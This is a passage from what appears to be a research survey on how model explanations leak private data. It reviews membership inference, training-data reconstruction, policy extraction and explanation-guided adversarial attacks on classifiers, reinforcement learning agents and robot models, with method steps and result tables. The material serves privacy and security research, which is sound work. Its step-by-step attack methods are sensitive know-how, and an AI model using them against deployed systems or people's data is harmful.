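The attack works because training makes a network confident about its training records and pushes the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input hardly affect the output. If a model turns a single linear score into a probability p, its gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), as for a softmax policy. This product falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, which reduces the variance by a factor of more than 600.

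In this simple model, however, the size of the gradient depends only on p, so an attacker who can already see p learns nothing more about membership from the gradient. Larger networks could behave differently, but they mostly didn't in the experiments.

Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on six datasets. Half of the records they tested were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "label check" column in this table, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the membership advantage of a much simpler attack, in which the attacker knows the record's correct label and guesses "member" whenever the model predicts that label.

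| Data | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Label check | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.46 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 | No |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.40 | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 | No |
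| Adult (census income) | 104 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | No |

The gradient attack failed on the photographs because gradient variance differs so much from one image to the next, even though the networks had memorised a great deal. On the hospital and census data, the networks had barely overfitted, so the attack had little to detect. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi et al., 2026) puts the gradient attack's best accuracy at about 60%, an advantage of 0.20. The label check gives a larger advantage on both datasets where the gradient attack worked.

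Shokri and colleagues also trained attack networks on the explanation, the prediction and the loss (the model's error on the correct label) together. These networks did no better than the best attack using only one of the three. The explanation therefore added almost no leakage for an attacker who knew the loss. It matters more when the publisher hides the confidence scores and the attacker doesn't know the correct label.

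In further tests on artificial data, gradient size and membership were almost unrelated when there were fewer than about 100 features. With few features, 20,000 records fill the space so densely that members and non-members are equally likely to lie near the boundary. The relationship appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features, then faded as the networks began to fail at the task.

### Why two studies disagree about SmoothGrad

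Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing when they attacked SmoothGrad or LIME, which both use altered copies of the input. They suggest this is because the altered copies don't resemble real data, so the model's behaviour on them reveals little about what it memorised. If so, these explanations are private only because they are less faithful to the model.

The evidence on LIME is limited. Because LIME is slow to compute, it was tested on models trained on just 1,000 records of the Purchase and Texas data. The ordinary gradient attack also failed on the small Purchase models, so only the Texas result suggests that LIME is safer.

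Liu, Wu and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Please Tell Me More*. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers trained on four image datasets, using seven kinds of explanation. An attack network given the loss and the explanation, as in Shokri and colleagues' work, did about as well as an attack that used only the model's outputs. They then used the explanation to decide how to alter the image, instead of looking for signs of membership in the explanation itself.

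The attacker replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, with averages of neighbouring pixels. After each step, the attacker resubmits the image and records how far the model's confidence has fallen. The attacker then repeats the process from the lowest-ranked pixels. An attack network, trained on a shadow model, learns to recognise the patterns typical of members, the images in the model's training set. Confidence tends to fall faster for members, perhaps because the model relies more on their most important features. The difference remained even among images on which the model's loss was equally small.

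Liu and colleagues measured success by how many members the attack caught when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members. They also ran the attack without explanations, blanking out patches of similar colour instead:

| Images | Standard attack on outputs | New attack, no explanations | New attack, with explanations | Marginal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% | 0.4–1.3 points |
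| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% | 0.4–0.7 points |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% | 1.3–1.7 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% | 0–0.8 points |

The ranges run from the least to the most revealing of the seven explanations. On CIFAR-100, the attack with SmoothGrad caught ten times as many members as the standard attack. Most of that gain came from the repeated queries and the better attack network, and the explanation added only 1.3 percentage points. Each group of CIFAR-100 images has 15,000 members and 15,000 non-members, so at 15 false alarms the attacker would catch about 780 members with SmoothGrad and 585 without it.

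Even these figures are not exact, because the attack blanks out patches when run without explanations and individual pixels when run with them. In a separate check on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues picked the pixels at random and kept the rest of the attack unchanged. This attack identified 3.4% of members, compared with 5.0% when they used Grad-CAM, another kind of saliency map, to pick the pixels. By these two checks, explanations add between about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points to the share of members identified on this dataset.

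SmoothGrad resisted the attack of Shokri and colleagues but leaked the most of the seven explanations under the attack of Liu and colleagues. These results are compatible because averaging many gradients evens out the variance that the first attack measures, but also shows more accurately which pixels matter, which the second attack depends on. The second attack is the usual test of fidelity, applied to one image at a time. Of the seven methods, those that did better on this test generally leaked more.

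The attackers also had different access. The first needs only one explanation for each record, while the second has to submit many altered images and read the model's confidence each time, so someone who receives only a finished saliency map can't carry out the second attack. In the main experiments, the second attacker also knew the network's architecture and had images from the same source as the training data. Having images from the same source made little difference. With shadow models trained on images from a different source, the attack on CIFAR-10 still identified 1.0% of members, down from 1.2%.

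An attacker with enough computing power gains less. When Liu and colleagues added their features to LiRA, a strong attack that compares the target with many shadow models, the share of CIFAR-10 members it identified rose from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 shadow models, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. These gains reflect both the extra queries and the explanations.

### Explanations that contain training records

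Some explanations consist of training records. The influence method that Shokri and colleagues tested estimates how much removing one training record and retraining would change the model's loss on an input, and it shows the user the records with the largest effect. A training record often has a large effect on the model's prediction for that same record. An attacker can therefore submit a record, and if the explanation includes it, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training data.

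When the explanation showed the five most influential records, this simple test exposed 21% of the training records in the Adult data, 24% in a set of dog and fish pictures, and 63% in the Hospital data. Each model was a logistic regression trained on about 2,000 records.

Unusual records were often more exposed. Bird pictures made up 0.6% of the dog and fish dataset, and explanations showing only the most influential record exposed 64% of them, compared with 16% of all the pictures. In the Hospital data, explanations with five records exposed every child under ten. But these groups were tiny, with about 11 bird pictures and 4 young children in each training set. The pattern also doesn't always hold, since people under 20 in the Adult data were much less exposed than average.

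Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover the whole training set without knowing any of it. Random queries kept returning the same few influential records, so they designed an algorithm that works out where the records it has already found have no influence, and sends its next query there. For 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish pictures, it recovered the 2,048 numbers that the model used to represent the picture. On the Adult and Hospital data it recovered less than 5% of the records, because the number of features limits how many it can find.

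The attack needs about as many queries for each record as there are features, which comes to about 3.7 million queries for the dog and fish pictures. A publisher could stop this attack by limiting queries, but the simple test needs only one query per record.

Müssener and colleagues studied seven kinds of explanation that contain training data in some form, using census and heart disease records. Most of their attackers couldn't query the model and saw only the explanations. The easiest target was an explainer that lists the training records most similar to the input. A training record is its own nearest neighbour, so the attack was right every time.

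Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots can also reveal training data, though less obviously. An ICE plot has a curve for each training record showing how the model's prediction would change if one feature changed. Suppose a model gives a 0.37 risk of heart disease to a patient aged 54 with a cholesterol level of 240. The patient's curve passes through 0.37 at 54 in the age plot and at 240 in the cholesterol plot. If 0.37 is the only value that appears on both curves, and it appears only once on each, an attacker who knows that the two curves belong to the same patient can read off the patient's age and cholesterol without knowing anything else about the patient beforehand.

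This attack recovered many records from neural networks, which give almost every record a different prediction, but none from decision trees that predicted only 0 or 1. When counterfactuals are taken from the training data, an attacker can ask for counterfactuals of a target record, then for counterfactuals of those, and check whether the target appears. These counterfactuals were vulnerable in every test, with attack accuracy above 60%.

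Müssener and colleagues also report high accuracy against SHAP on every dataset and model, whereas Liu and colleagues found small effects. But Müssener and colleagues' attacker has a published plot of the feature values and SHAP scores of every training record, and checks whether the target's values and scores appear in it. The scores are nearly unique to each record, so a match strongly indicates that the target was in the training data. The attack requires the plot, so someone who receives SHAP scores only for their own record can't use it.

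None of these experiments includes an attacker who has the model's predictions but no explanations, so they compare attacks only with guessing. Such an attacker would have done better than guessing on some of the models. The decision trees grew until they classified their training data perfectly, so an attacker who assumed that every correctly labelled record came from the training data would have an advantage equal to the tree's error rate on new records.

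### Reconstructing the input

Explanations can also expose the input they explain. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), researchers have reconstructed faces from explanations, inferred people's race and gender from them, and recovered private inputs from Shapley values on commercial platforms. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on handwritten digits and small photographs that became significantly more accurate with explanations.

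Some explanations of linear models report each feature's weight multiplied by its value, so anyone who knows the weights can divide by them to get the values. If a patient's income has a weight of 0.5 and a reported contribution of 20, the income is 40. This suggests that publishing explanations for a home robot's policy could reveal something about what its camera saw, even if the publisher withheld the pictures.

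### From classifiers to policies

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) screened 1,943 studies published between 2019 and 2024 and found 57 on the conflict between privacy and explanation. Almost all the explanation methods it describes are for supervised models. It sorts the methods into readable models, examples, background knowledge and feature scores. It has no category for methods that rank the moments in an agent's run, which suggests that little of this literature is about agents.

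None of the experiments in this section attacked an agent either, so their implications for policies have to be inferred from how each attack works.

Two consecutive states of the Pong agent share three of their four frames, so if one state were left out of the training data, the data would probably still contain a near-copy of it. This suggests that an attacker can rarely tell whether a single state was in the training data, and that it would seldom matter if they could. For Cart-Pole, where the state is only four numbers, the results on artificial data also suggest that gradient variance would reveal very little.

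The attacker could try to identify whole trajectories by averaging the evidence over many states. As a hypothetical example, suppose that explanations for members and non-members both follow a bell curve and differ on average by a tenth of a standard deviation. One state would give the attacker a membership advantage of about 0.04, and a thousand independent states would raise it to 0.89. But if every pair of states had a correlation of 0.1, a thousand states would carry only as much information as about ten independent ones, and the advantage would be 0.13. An attacker who sees only actions can also average over a trajectory, so a large advantage with explanations would not mean that the marginal leakage was large.

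A classifier has a fixed list of training records, but a reinforcement learning agent usually generates its own data. The Pong agent of Mnih and colleagues overwrote its memory as it played, so an early frame may have affected the network thousands of updates ago and then been deleted. A fully trained agent also tends to repeat what it did late in training, and new games may look much like games it learned from. This suggests that membership in the training data is harder to detect for such an agent, and even harder to define. Shadow models would also take more work, because the attacker would need the environment or a good simulator and would have to train each agent from scratch. These difficulties mostly disappear for agents that learn offline, which are also the agents most likely to be trained on private data.

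The gradient attack relies on training to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Training an action-value network like the Pong agent's doesn't do this, because there are no correct labels. When the ball is far away, moving up may be just as good as moving down, and the two values should stay close however often the agent has been in that state. This suggests that a state near the boundary between two actions may be one the agent has been in many times, so the threshold that works for classifiers could fail.

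The attacker also can't compare the agent's action with a correct label, because nobody has recorded the correct action. They could instead check whether the agent's action values fit the rewards that followed, but only if they can see both. If this makes the attack without explanations weak, explanations might help the attacker relatively more than they do with classifiers. This is also an inference that no experiment here tests.

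A publisher who attaches a saliency map to every step of a Pong game releases thousands of explanations, but they cover only the states that occur in that game. AUTOLYCUS and the attack of Liu and colleagues base each query on earlier answers, so presumably neither would work on a published recording. Training a copy to match the published gradients would still work in principle, but the states would be less varied than the separate images that Milli and colleagues used, so the saving in training examples could be smaller.

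If the explanations include training trajectories, a long run of the policy may keep showing the same few. This is an inference from an experiment by Shokri and colleagues, in which random queries kept returning the same records even though the queries were more varied than the states in a run.

The classifier results probably apply best to a policy that learns offline to imitate recorded decisions, such as doctors' choices of treatment. Like a classifier, such a policy has a fixed set of training records, and the recorded action serves as the label. The states of one patient are still correlated, but a patient's history may have only a few dozen steps, and the attacker wants to identify the patient, not a single step. This suggests that a hospital that published gradients for such a policy would face much the same risk as one that published them for a classifier.

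## Experiments on agents that publish no explanations

Researchers have used records of agents' states and actions to copy their policies, identify the trajectories they were trained on, and reconstruct their training environments. The attackers in these experiments received no explanations, so their results give the "success without explanations" term in the formula for marginal leakage. Where that success is already close to perfect, an explanation can add little.

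### Copying a policy by watching it

Imitation learning is a family of methods for learning a task from recordings of an expert. The expert is usually a person, but it can also be somebody else's agent. Behzadan and Hsu tried this on Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right and earns a point for every step that the pole on it stays up, to a maximum of 500. Their attacker has a simulator of the task and can see the target's states, actions and rewards. The copying works as follows:

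1. Record between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of the target's play, which is only two to ten full-length games.
2. Train an action-value network on the recording. The training pushes the value of the action that the target took above the value of the alternative by a set margin, and keeps the values consistent with the rewards that followed.
3. Let the network continue learning by playing in the simulator.

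The target agents were trained with DQN, A2C or PPO. Mnih and colleagues used DQN to train their Pong agent, while A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. Behzadan and Hsu used the copies after 100,000 training steps, before the copies had become expert players, because they wanted them only for preparing attacks.

In the first attack, a second agent learns when to interfere with the target, and the copy determines the worst action to force on the target. The targets lost between 478 and 491 of their 500 points on average, after 6 to 11 disturbances per game. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every disturbance would produce the action the attacker wanted. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a copy to beat a Cart-Pole agent, because pushing the cart the same way every time topples the pole in about ten steps.

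The second attack is better evidence that the copies were useful. The attacker uses the copy's gradient to find a tiny change to the state that makes the copy switch actions, then shows the altered state to the original. This table, calculated from their counts per 500-step game, gives the share of steps on which the original switched too:

| Steps observed | DQN target | A2C target | PPO target |
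|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| 2,500 | 16% | 30% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 15% |

Behzadan and Hsu did not test random changes of the same size, which would also have switched some actions. But the size limit was the same in every row, so the steep fall for the DQN target suggests that the quality of the copy matters. Behzadan and Hsu did not measure how often the copies agreed with the originals, so we can't tell how good a copy has to be.

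If the owner published gradients of the agent's own scores, the attacker could presumably use those instead of copying the agent. Publishing them would then leak the most additional information to an attacker who had observed very little.

### Guessing the training algorithm first

Chen and colleagues found that imitation worked badly when the copy and the target used different training algorithms, so their attacker first works out which algorithm the owner used. For each of two games, Cart-Pole and Pong, the researchers trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent. They then trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to identify the algorithm from up to 200 actions.

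In Cart-Pole, the network correctly identified the algorithm used to train an agent 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 99% for agents trained with PPO and 54% for those trained with ACER. Accuracy was higher in Pong, perhaps because Pong has six actions and Cart-Pole only two.

These figures may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues split the sequences randomly into training and test sets, so the network probably trained on other sequences from the agents it was tested on. When they trained new Cart-Pole targets with different learning rates or for longer, accuracy was 78–80%. It fell to 72% when the targets had an extra layer.

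They also applied LIME to find which actions revealed the algorithm, and found, for example, that DQN agents tended to stay idle early in the sequence. Because LIME was explaining the attacker's own classifier, this did not test what the target's explanations would leak.

Once the attacker knows the algorithm, they copy the policy with generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the target's behaviour from the copy's, while the copy learns to behave so that the discriminator can't tell them apart. The attacker repeats the whole process until the copy's return matches the target's.

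Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the copies only in Cart-Pole. In one example with a PPO target, the copy's return was lower than the target's on the first attempt but matched it on the second. A copy that used PPO to imitate an ACER agent never matched it.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two policies' action probabilities, was below 0.05 in 97% of states for a PPO target and its copy. A copy could still differ noticeably from its target in a state that meets this threshold, since an agent that pushes left half the time and one that pushes left about three quarters of the time are roughly 0.05 apart. The 97% figure is therefore not the share of the time that the two policies chose the same action.

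The copy was still much closer to the target than a separately trained PPO agent was. That matters because a thief may have little use for this attack. The attacker needs a simulator and trains 250 agents in it to build the classifier, and Chen and colleagues say the imitation itself costs about as much as training a new agent. Someone who can do all this could train a good Cart-Pole player without the target. What they gain from copying is the target's particular behaviour, which is useful for reconnaissance. (The copies also lost any watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets an owner prove where a copy came from.)

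Chen and colleagues used Pong to test the algorithm classifier and to check whether altered screens that fool one agent also fool another. The altered screens worked better when both agents used the same algorithm. This result shows that knowing the algorithm helps an attacker, but it doesn't show how closely imitation can copy a Pong agent. Bastani and colleagues' DAGGER tree is better evidence of how close a copy can get, although the tree did not have to learn from pixels.

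Later work hasn't clearly replaced these figures. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes extraction attacks on such agents as limited. It covers both attacks above and a newer one, Stealthy Imitation, which copies a policy through black-box queries.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack built only from recordings of safe behaviour. The attacker uses the recordings to learn which situations the controller avoids and how the robot moves, and to train a substitute policy. The attacker then looks for changes to the robot's observations that would lead the substitute into an unsafe situation, and tries the same changes on the real controller. Building the attack takes no queries to the controller, so an owner could not prevent it by limiting queries.

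*Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) extends the first stage of Chen and colleagues' attack to hyper-parameters, the settings a developer chooses for training. The attacker generates states in which agents trained with different settings act differently, then infers the target's settings from its actions. Accuracy was above 90% in some cases, including PPO agents in Cart-Pole.

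### Recognising training trajectories

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues attacked agents that learn offline. They used three simulated robots, Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two legs) and Ant (four legs). An exploring agent recorded trajectories, and a second agent learned from them. The attacker saw only how the second agent behaved after training and tried to determine whether a particular trajectory was among the recordings.

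The attacker uses their own recorded trajectories to train shadow agents. The attacker then pairs each recorded trajectory with one that the trained agent produced from the same starting state, keeps only the actions, and labels the pair by whether the agent was trained on that recording. They train a classifier to predict this label and apply it to pairs from the target agent. The individual version of the attack tests one recorded trajectory at a time, while the collective version tests 50 together.

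| Robot | Maximum steps per trajectory | Accuracy, one trajectory | Accuracy, 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Hopper | 500 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Ant | 200 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The abstract claims more than 84% accuracy for single trajectories and 97% for collections in all three tasks, slightly more than the detailed results support. Some averages are also uncertain, such as the 0.84 for Hopper, which has an error of ±0.11 over five runs.

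If members and non-members were equally common, an accuracy of 0.84 would mean a membership advantage of 0.68, and an accuracy of 0.97 would mean an advantage of 0.94. Explanations could then add at most 0.06 to the advantage of an attacker with 50 long Hopper trajectories. They could add far more for an attacker with a single ten-step HalfCheetah trajectory, whose advantage from actions alone is about 0.10.

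The attack may not detect membership in the strict sense. The training method, BCQ, makes an agent favour actions like those in its data, so the agent reproduces some of the exploring agent's behaviour. If the non-member trajectories came from a different exploring agent, the classifier could succeed by identifying which exploring agent's behaviour the target had learned. That would be enough for a company that wanted to know whether a competitor had used its data, but it would not tell an attacker whether a particular patient's history was in a hospital's dataset.

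### Why a whole trajectory can be easier to identify than a step

A trajectory gives the attacker many states to average over, and it also contains the order of the actions. This order can carry over to the trained agent even though offline training usually shuffles the recorded steps, because the agent still acts in sequence and each action affects the state in which it chooses the next one. If it has learned to respond as the exploring agent did, it will tend to reproduce similar sequences.

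Gomrokchi and colleagues tested this by training the attack classifier on artificial trajectories, made by drawing actions at random from the whole set of recordings. The classifier's accuracy fell significantly on all three robots. However, each artificial trajectory mixes actions from many real ones, so this procedure destroys more than the order of the actions.

The attack's accuracy also rose with trajectory length, but longer trajectories both gave the attacker more evidence and produced better-trained agents, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. Gomrokchi and colleagues think better agents are easier to attack because their behaviour has a more predictable relationship to the training data. The researchers did not try to identify single steps.

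*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared steps and trajectories directly. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and outputs a movement for a robot. Like the hospital policy that imitates doctors' decisions, these models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues trained each model on about 200 demonstrations, half of a set, and kept the other half as non-members.

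The simplest attack gives the model an image from a demonstration and measures the error between the model's movement and the recorded one. A small error suggests the model learned from that step. To test a whole trajectory, the attacker averages the errors across its steps. Other attacks use the probabilities the model assigns to possible movements.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over four sets of tasks. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. OpenVLA and π0-fast are the study's two main models.

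| What the attacker uses | OpenVLA, one step | OpenVLA, trajectory | π0-fast, one step | π0-fast, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the movement | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Model's confidence in its own movement | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the recorded movement | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness of the movements | – | 1.00 | – | 0.61 |

Averaging over the trajectory made the attacks on OpenVLA almost perfect, but it did not help the attack on π0-fast that uses movement error. That attack missed between one and four of every 100 member trajectories even at a 5% false positive rate, possibly because the model made large errors throughout those trajectories, in which case averaging would not help. The smoothness attack also worked far better on OpenVLA than on π0-fast, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

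The smoothness attack doesn't require the recorded movements, but the attacker must have the images and submit them to the model. Someone who only watches the robot at work couldn't carry out any of these attacks. Each test also included only 100 non-member trajectories, too few to show whether an attack would still work at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand.

The results suggest that marginal leakage, which is what an explanation reveals beyond what an attacker can already learn, would be small for these models. An attacker who has a complete demonstration and can query OpenVLA hardly needs an explanation. An explanation could still help an attacker who has only one step of a demonstration, or one who knows only π0-fast's confidence in its movements. But these models trained for a long time on a few hundred demonstrations. If a hospital trained a policy on many more patients, with less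 repetition, the policy's actions might reveal less, and its explanations could then add more.

Stopping the training early would not help much. Before OpenVLA trained on the demonstrations, the error attack on single steps did no better than guessing. After 1,000 training steps, the model completed 60% of its tasks and the attack's AUC was already 0.80. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them made the attack less accurate, but also made the robot much worse at its tasks. Switching off random parts of the network while it ran was the best compromise, reducing the AUC to 0.72 and lowering the success rate from about 70% to 67%.

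*Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs* (Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that protecting each step separately isn't enough, because an attacker can combine small clues from many steps. The paper doesn't test this, but the OpenVLA results are a good example of the problem.

Agents that learn by trial and error usually have no recorded correct actions to compare their behaviour with. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes an audit that works without them, for language models that learn from problems with automatically checkable answers. The auditor compares the trained model with a reference model and looks for problems on which their behaviour has diverged. This suits language models because the developer chooses a definite list of problems in advance, even though the model generates its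 own answers.

A dataset's owner can use the same methods to find out whether somebody trained on it without permission. *PrivORL* (2025), which proposes differentially private synthetic data for offline agents, cites ORL-Auditor, a 2024 auditing method for offline reinforcement learning.

### Reconstructing the training environment

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues doubted that membership inference makes sense for an agent that collects its own data. They tried to infer the environment instead, starting with the floor plan where a navigation agent had trained.

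The floor plans were grids of 7 by 7 cells, each either free or part of a wall. At every step, the agent received the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions and chose to move up, down, left or right, or to stay. The attacker could query the policy and knew the reward function, the position of the goal, and some general facts about buildings, such as that walls are one cell thick and every free cell is reachable.

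The attack is a search by trial and error:

1. Generate random floor plans that fit the known facts.
2. For each one, train an agent and count the states in which it acts like the target.
3. Keep the best floor plans, combine parts of them to make new ones, and flip a few cells at random.
4. Repeat for many rounds, then start again from other random plans and choose the best result overall.

Pan and colleagues tested this genetic search on 20 floor plans, along with two simpler searches. In one, they generated floor plans at random, and in the other, a reinforcement learning agent edited the plan cell by cell. They attacked a DQN agent, which gives only its chosen action, and a policy gradient agent, which gives a probability for every action. The table shows the share of cells that each search got right:

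| Search | DQN agent | Policy gradient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 71% |
| Genetic | 90% | 96% |

The genetic search got about 44 of the 49 cells right for the DQN agent and 47 for the policy gradient agent. Random search is a useful baseline, but it would also help to know how many cells an attacker would get right by calling every cell free, since most cells in a floor plan may be free.

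Pan and colleagues attribute the higher score for the policy gradient agent to its action probabilities, which carry more information than a single action. This is plausible, and would suggest that explanations based on those probabilities could leak more than the actions do. But the two agents also trained differently, and the reinforcement learning search did worse on the policy gradient agent. A cleaner test would be to attack the same agent twice, once with its probabilities and once with only its actions.

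In the second attack, the attacker already has a list of possible environments, such as robots with heavy or light torsos or roads with more or less friction, and wants to know which one the agent trained in. The attacker trains several agents in each environment, runs every agent in all of them, and records the average and variance of its returns. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict an agent's training environment from these results, runs the target agent through the same tests, and uses the classifier to identify where it trained.

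| Task | Candidates | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81% | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 82% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | 9 | 89% | 11% |
| TORCS (a driving simulator) | 5 | 94% | 20% |

The attacker has to identify the training environment from the pattern of the target's returns across all the candidate environments, because the highest return alone is not enough. A driving agent trained on a normal road, for example, did equally well on rough and very rough ones. The attacker must therefore be able to run the policy in every candidate, and the candidates must include the true environment or something close to it.

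Both attacks work because an agent often learns habits that suit only its training environment. Pan and colleagues suggest that an agent that could find its way through any building would reveal much less about the one where it trained. Training in many environments might therefore improve privacy as well as performance, although they did not test this.

### Inferring what the agent observes

The trajectories an attacker records may not include everything the agent observes. A trading agent's purchases might be public, for instance, while the market indicators it relies on are secret. *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models* (2023) describes two attacks that target such information by analysing trajectories. One infers which variables the policy observes, and the other infers their values. The paper reports a high success rate for both.

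A feature-level explanation could make the first of these attacks unnecessary. If the owner of the trading agent published a score for each named indicator, anyone could see which indicators the agent used and how much each one mattered. The indicators' values would remain secret unless the explanation also showed them or let the attacker calculate them, as with the linear models that report each weight multiplied by its indicator's value. Publishing explanations may therefore be riskier for an owner who wants to hide the agent's inputs than for one who wants to hide training trajectories that the agent's actions already reveal.

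## Experiments that use explanations to attack agents

Attackers rarely need an explanation if they can interfere with an agent at every step, but they have to choose their moments well if they can interfere only a few times. Most experiments that attack agents with explanations therefore use state-level explanations, which rank the moments of a run by importance.

### Timing an attack by the agent's preferences

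The first attacks on Atari agents altered every frame slightly. That makes the attack easier to detect, and it wastes effort, because a wrong move in Pong costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. For an agent that outputs action probabilities, they measured the strength of preference in state s as the largest probability minus the smallest:

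c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker interferes whenever c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. In a hypothetical example, a Pong agent gives its three moves probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 when the ball is about to reach the paddle, so c is 0.85. When the ball is at the other end, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so c is 0.01. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would alter only the frame with the ball near the paddle. For agents that compute action values, Lin and colleagues first turned the values into probabilities with a softmax.

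At each chosen moment, the attacker searches for a small change to the frame that makes the agent take the action it originally ranked lowest. In one game of Pong, a change at step 84 sent the paddle down instead of up, and the agent missed the ball. A change at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score. Across five Atari games, the timed attack reduced the agents' reward as much as altering every frame did, but altered only a quarter as many frames.

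This attacker received no explanation, but c(s) resembles the scores from an explanation method called LazyMDP, which rates each state by how far the value of the best action exceeds the average value of the actions. An owner who published these scores would reveal roughly when to attack, which is one of the attack's two parts. However, an attacker who can already see the agent's action probabilities can work out the timing with a single subtraction.

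### Learning the critical moments from results

An agent can strongly prefer one action even where the choice makes no difference to the result. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, look for the time steps that best predict the result itself. Their method needs only recorded states, actions and rewards:

1. Record many games and the result of each.
2. Have a recurrent network read each game and summarise every step, and the game as a whole, as lists of numbers.
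3. Turn the summaries into one value per step with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs. Similar steps get similar values even when they come from different games, and so do the steps of similar games.
4. Predict the result as a weighted sum of these values, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where fₜ is the value at step t and wₜ is its weight. The steps with the largest weights are the most important.

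All the parts train together. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every game, so the explanation is a ranking of step numbers. It might show that steps 60 to 75 matter most, whatever is on the screen. An attacker could use such a ranking just by counting steps. This presumably works best when similar events happen at about the same step in every game.

To attack an agent, Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 games that it had won and picked the 30 steps that were most often critical. They then ran 500 new games and forced the agent to act randomly at those steps. They did the same with four other explainers, which all score steps using a recurrent network that predicts the result. They tested three games: a version of Pong in which each game is a single point, and two games with humanoid robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past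 a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

This table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points:

| Explainer | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | −19.9 | −32.5 | −21.8 |
| Gradient saliency | −30.3 | −29.3 | −37.9 |
| Attention | −25.3 | −33.9 | −41.2 |
| Rationale Net | −29.2 | −30.0 | −7.1 |
| EDGE | −65.5 | −35.1 | −43.5 |

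The results show a clear advantage for EDGE over the next best explainer only in Pong, where it was far ahead. In the two robot games, it beat the attention method by only one or two points, and the standard deviations over three runs were between two and six points.

This table also compares explainers only with one another. It has no control in which the attacker picks the 30 steps without an explanation.

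### Interfering at random steps

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues ran that control for Pong in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023). Their explainer, the Deep State Identifier, needs only videos of games and their results. One network learns to predict the result from the frames. A second network gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and is trained so that a few high-scoring frames should be enough to predict the result and the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it.

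Liu and colleagues followed the EDGE protocol and interfered at the 30 highest-scoring steps. They tried explainers trained on games by one policy and on games by several, and attacked both familiar and unfamiliar agents. The figures are again changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Agent attacked | 30 random steps | Explainer trained on one policy | Explainer trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
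| Seen in training | −54.9 | −77.7 | −85.9 |
| Unseen, different random seed | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Unseen, different amount of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
| Unseen, different network | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

(The paper prints the first random figure without a minus sign, presumably by mistake.)

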